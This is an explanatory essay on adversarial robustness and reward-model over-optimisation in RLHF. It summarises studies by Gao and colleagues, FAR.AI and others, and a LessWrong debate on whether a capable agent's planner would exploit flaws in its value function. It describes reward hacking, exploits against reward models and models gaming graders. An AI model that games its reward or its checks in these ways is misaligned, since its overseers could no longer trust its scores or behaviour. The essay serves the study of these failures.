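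Carlini also gives an example of how misleading weaker tests can be. A defence at a leading security conference had 92% accuracy on untouched CIFAR-10 images. When he ran the attack in the defenders' own code, accuracy appeared to rise to 100% on the images he tried. The rise meant the attack was moving in the wrong direction, so he reversed it by changing one character, and accuracy fell to 5%.

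If a determined attacker can't make a system fail, accidental failures are probably rare. But they may be rare even if the attacker succeeds, because a search can find inputs that would almost never occur by chance. Nearly every system that researchers have attacked seriously has failed, so worst-case tests seldom provide the reassurance Carlini describes. They are also of little use for estimating how often a medical scanner with no attackers will make a mistake.

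Carlini's argument is stronger where attackers do exist. Average results on fixed attacks misled the developers of most of the published defences that Nasr and colleagues retested. Carlini also says he can tell within two days whether a defence for an image classifier works, but that nobody knows how to do this for a language model, partly because no formula defines when an answer counts as bomb-making instructions.

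He advises AI alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend, to avoid any approach that depends on solving adversarial examples first. By his count, researchers had written more than 9,000 papers on them in ten years and made little progress.

### When training is the attacker

One common training method may depend on that. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they will prefer. The main model then trains to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If the reward model gives some bad answers high scores, training will push the main model towards them. The search for high scores then has the same effect as an attack, even though no outsider is involved. Researchers call the result reward hacking or over-optimisation.

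*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from FAR.AI, argues that this threatens many plans for making advanced AI safe. Most of these plans use a helper model to train or check the main one, and the helper will have exploitable flaws like every other model. The essay rates the risk by how able the main model is to exploit the helper and how much it gains by doing so. Training against a reward model is high-risk because exploiting the reward model's errors directly raises the main model's score. Imitating human examples is less risky because training rewards matching the examples closely rather than scoring highly. Tools that only inspect the finished model are also less risky, although developers who keep adjusting a model until it passes inspection bring back some of the pressure to exploit the tools' flaws.

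FAR.AI's subjective guess was a 20% chance that someone would solve adversarial robustness before AI transforms the economy and society, a 45% chance that someone would solve it later, and a 35% chance that no one ever would. It set a low bar for "solved", requiring only that attackers cannot practically cause a catastrophe. FAR.AI recommends looking for methods that work even if the helper has flaws.

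### The over-optimisation curve

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how much training against a flawed reward model is too much. Asking people to judge enough answers would have been expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained smaller "proxy" models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's labels for pairs of answers. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and scored its answers with the gold model.

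They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other, best-of-n, changes nothing in the language model. It generates n answers and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. In both cases they measured how far the choice of answers had moved from the original model's by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For best-of-n it is log n − (n − 1)/n. With d as the square root of the divergence, the gold score followed

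$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

α describes how quickly the true score improves at first, and β how strongly the proxy's errors pull it down later. The values depend on the reward model and on how much data it learned from. The table uses made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.2 for best-of-n, where a score of 0 is the original model's average.

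| Answers compared | d | True score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.58 | 1.02 |

The proxy score keeps rising throughout, so a developer who watched only that score would see steady progress. Gao and colleagues suggest answer length as a possible example. If longer answers are always better in the training data, the reward model may learn to reward length itself. Choosing longer answers then helps until they are long enough, after which it only adds padding.

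The best-of-n formula, chosen using results for up to 1,000 answers, successfully predicted results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so their scores stayed reliable under more optimisation. More training data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were barely better than chance.

The decline is gentler than in the image classifiers, with no sudden collapse at a particular distance, so a developer who goes slightly past the peak loses little. But KL divergence has the same weakness as pixel distance. Gao and colleagues warn that a very small, well-aimed change can substantially alter a model's behaviour while adding little KL divergence, and that reinforcement learning needs far more divergence than best-of-n for the same effect. A safe limit for one method is therefore a poor guide to the limit for another.

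The study also left out two dangers. It used the gold model as the standard of truth, so answers that fooled both people and the reward model did not count as failures. Its language models were also too weak to manipulate the reward model deliberately, and the researchers thought such manipulation might break the pattern in more capable systems.

### Whether limits on optimisation are enough

Critics of FAR.AI's argument reply that a reward model only has to be right about the answers the main model currently gives. As those answers change, developers can collect new human judgements and update the reward model, and they can stop training before the true score starts to fall. On this view, the method still works when the reward model lacks robustness, but developers have to pay for more human feedback.

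The formulas of Gao and colleagues give this some support. Suppose developers split reinforcement learning into k rounds and train a new reward model for each. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up across rounds, the final true score rises by βd log k. With α = 1, β = 0.3 and d = 10, one round gives a score of 3.1 and four rounds give 7.3. Gao and colleagues had not tested these assumptions, and the gain cannot keep growing indefinitely as the rounds get shorter.

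How much optimisation a given amount of feedback can support is the subject of newer work. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model the problem as choosing among answers whose true quality follows a bell curve, with only M pairwise comparisons to go on. If σ is the spread of that quality, K the permitted KL divergence and s the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt, the improvement is at most

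$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2sM)\}}.$$

Once K exceeds the logarithm of the number of comparisons, further optimisation cannot raise this limit, because the comparisons contain no more information about which answers are good. The sensible optimisation budget therefore grows only with that logarithm. Ignoring constants, going from 1,000 comparisons to 1 million doubles the budget and raises the achievable improvement by about 40%.

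Aouad and colleagues tested the relationship with M by using a 70-billion-parameter model in place of people and training smaller reward models on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons. The square root of log M fitted the best achievable score well, and much better than M or its square root. For the smallest reward models, plain log M fitted about equally well, so the slow growth is more certain than the exact formula. The researchers chose among or reweighted existing answers instead of training the main model, and they have not yet tested the result with human judgements.

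This supports both the critics and FAR.AI. Developers can avoid over-optimisation by setting a limit, as the critics say. But to train a model far beyond its earlier abilities, they need a high limit, and the amount of feedback required to make that safe grows enormously. FAR.AI's worry applies mostly to that case, where people might be unable to judge answers quickly or well enough.

Most developers already add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. According to *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025), this penalty significantly reduces reward hacking but also restricts what the model can learn and sometimes lowers its performance. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the penalty worked like stopping training early. It didn't improve the true score at any given distance from the original model, though they thought other training settings might change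 that.

Training the main model directly on human comparisons, without a separate reward model, doesn't remove the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fitted these methods' results, with GPT-4's judgements standing in for the true score. Penalising long answers did not stop the decline, and may have made it worse.

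Recent reward models still have the flaws that FAR.AI described. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026) points out that good results on familiar text guarantee little about unfamiliar text, and studies attacks that are not language. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight reward models on 1,203 pairs of answers, one good and one written to exploit a known weakness, and found severe failures on some of the 13 kinds of exploit. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) examined reward models that grade each step of a model's reasoning. Language models trained against them reached near-perfect scores while the share of correct answers stopped improving, and part of the score gain came from writing style.

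Repairs help to some extent. *HARVE* makes a reward model less sensitive to known exploits without retraining it, but it needs examples of those exploits, so it may leave new ones open, as KataGo's patches did. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026), language models trained with adversarially trained reward models drifted less from the original and gave answers that a judge preferred. The strongest adversarial training was no better than a medium amount. The judge was itself a language model and may have shared some of the reward models' flaws, so its preferences are weaker evidence than human ratings would be.

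### Whether a finished agent would search for flaws

The argument about training does not settle what a powerful system would do after training. *Do the safety properties of powerful AI systems need to be adversarially robust?*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, begins with the objection that a system trying to break its own safety properties is already unsafe. On this view, designers should avoid building such a system rather than try to make its safety properties withstand its attacks.

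An attack can come from ordinary planning. Many designs for capable agents include a value function, which scores possible outcomes, and a planner, which searches for the plan with the highest score. If the value function gives an absurdly high score to some bad outcome, a good planner will tend to find a plan that leads to it. The agent doesn't have to intend harm for this to happen, because its value function scores the harmful plan as excellent.

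Another commenter replies by describing an agent that has learned to value diamonds but whose value function would also accept a certain kind of fake. Its training rewarded it for finding diamonds, so it has learned to think about geology and mining. It has no reason to examine its own value function for mistakes, and may never think of the fake. People similarly manage with values that a clever enough manipulator could exploit. The defender of the planning argument answers that the fakes are much easier to make in large numbers, so they would score far higher than any real diamonds, and that a general-purpose planner is good at finding such opportunities.

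How much robustness is enough depends on how the agent chooses its plans. An agent that generates thousands of plans and takes the highest-scoring one is doing best-of-n sampling, and Gao and colleagues showed that this finds the scorer's errors even when no one is looking for them. An agent that considers only a few plans suggested by past experience puts much less optimization pressure on its value function, and the diamond argument is more convincing in that case. Designers could limit the number of plans an agent compares, but the agent would then be less able to find unusual plans that are actually good.
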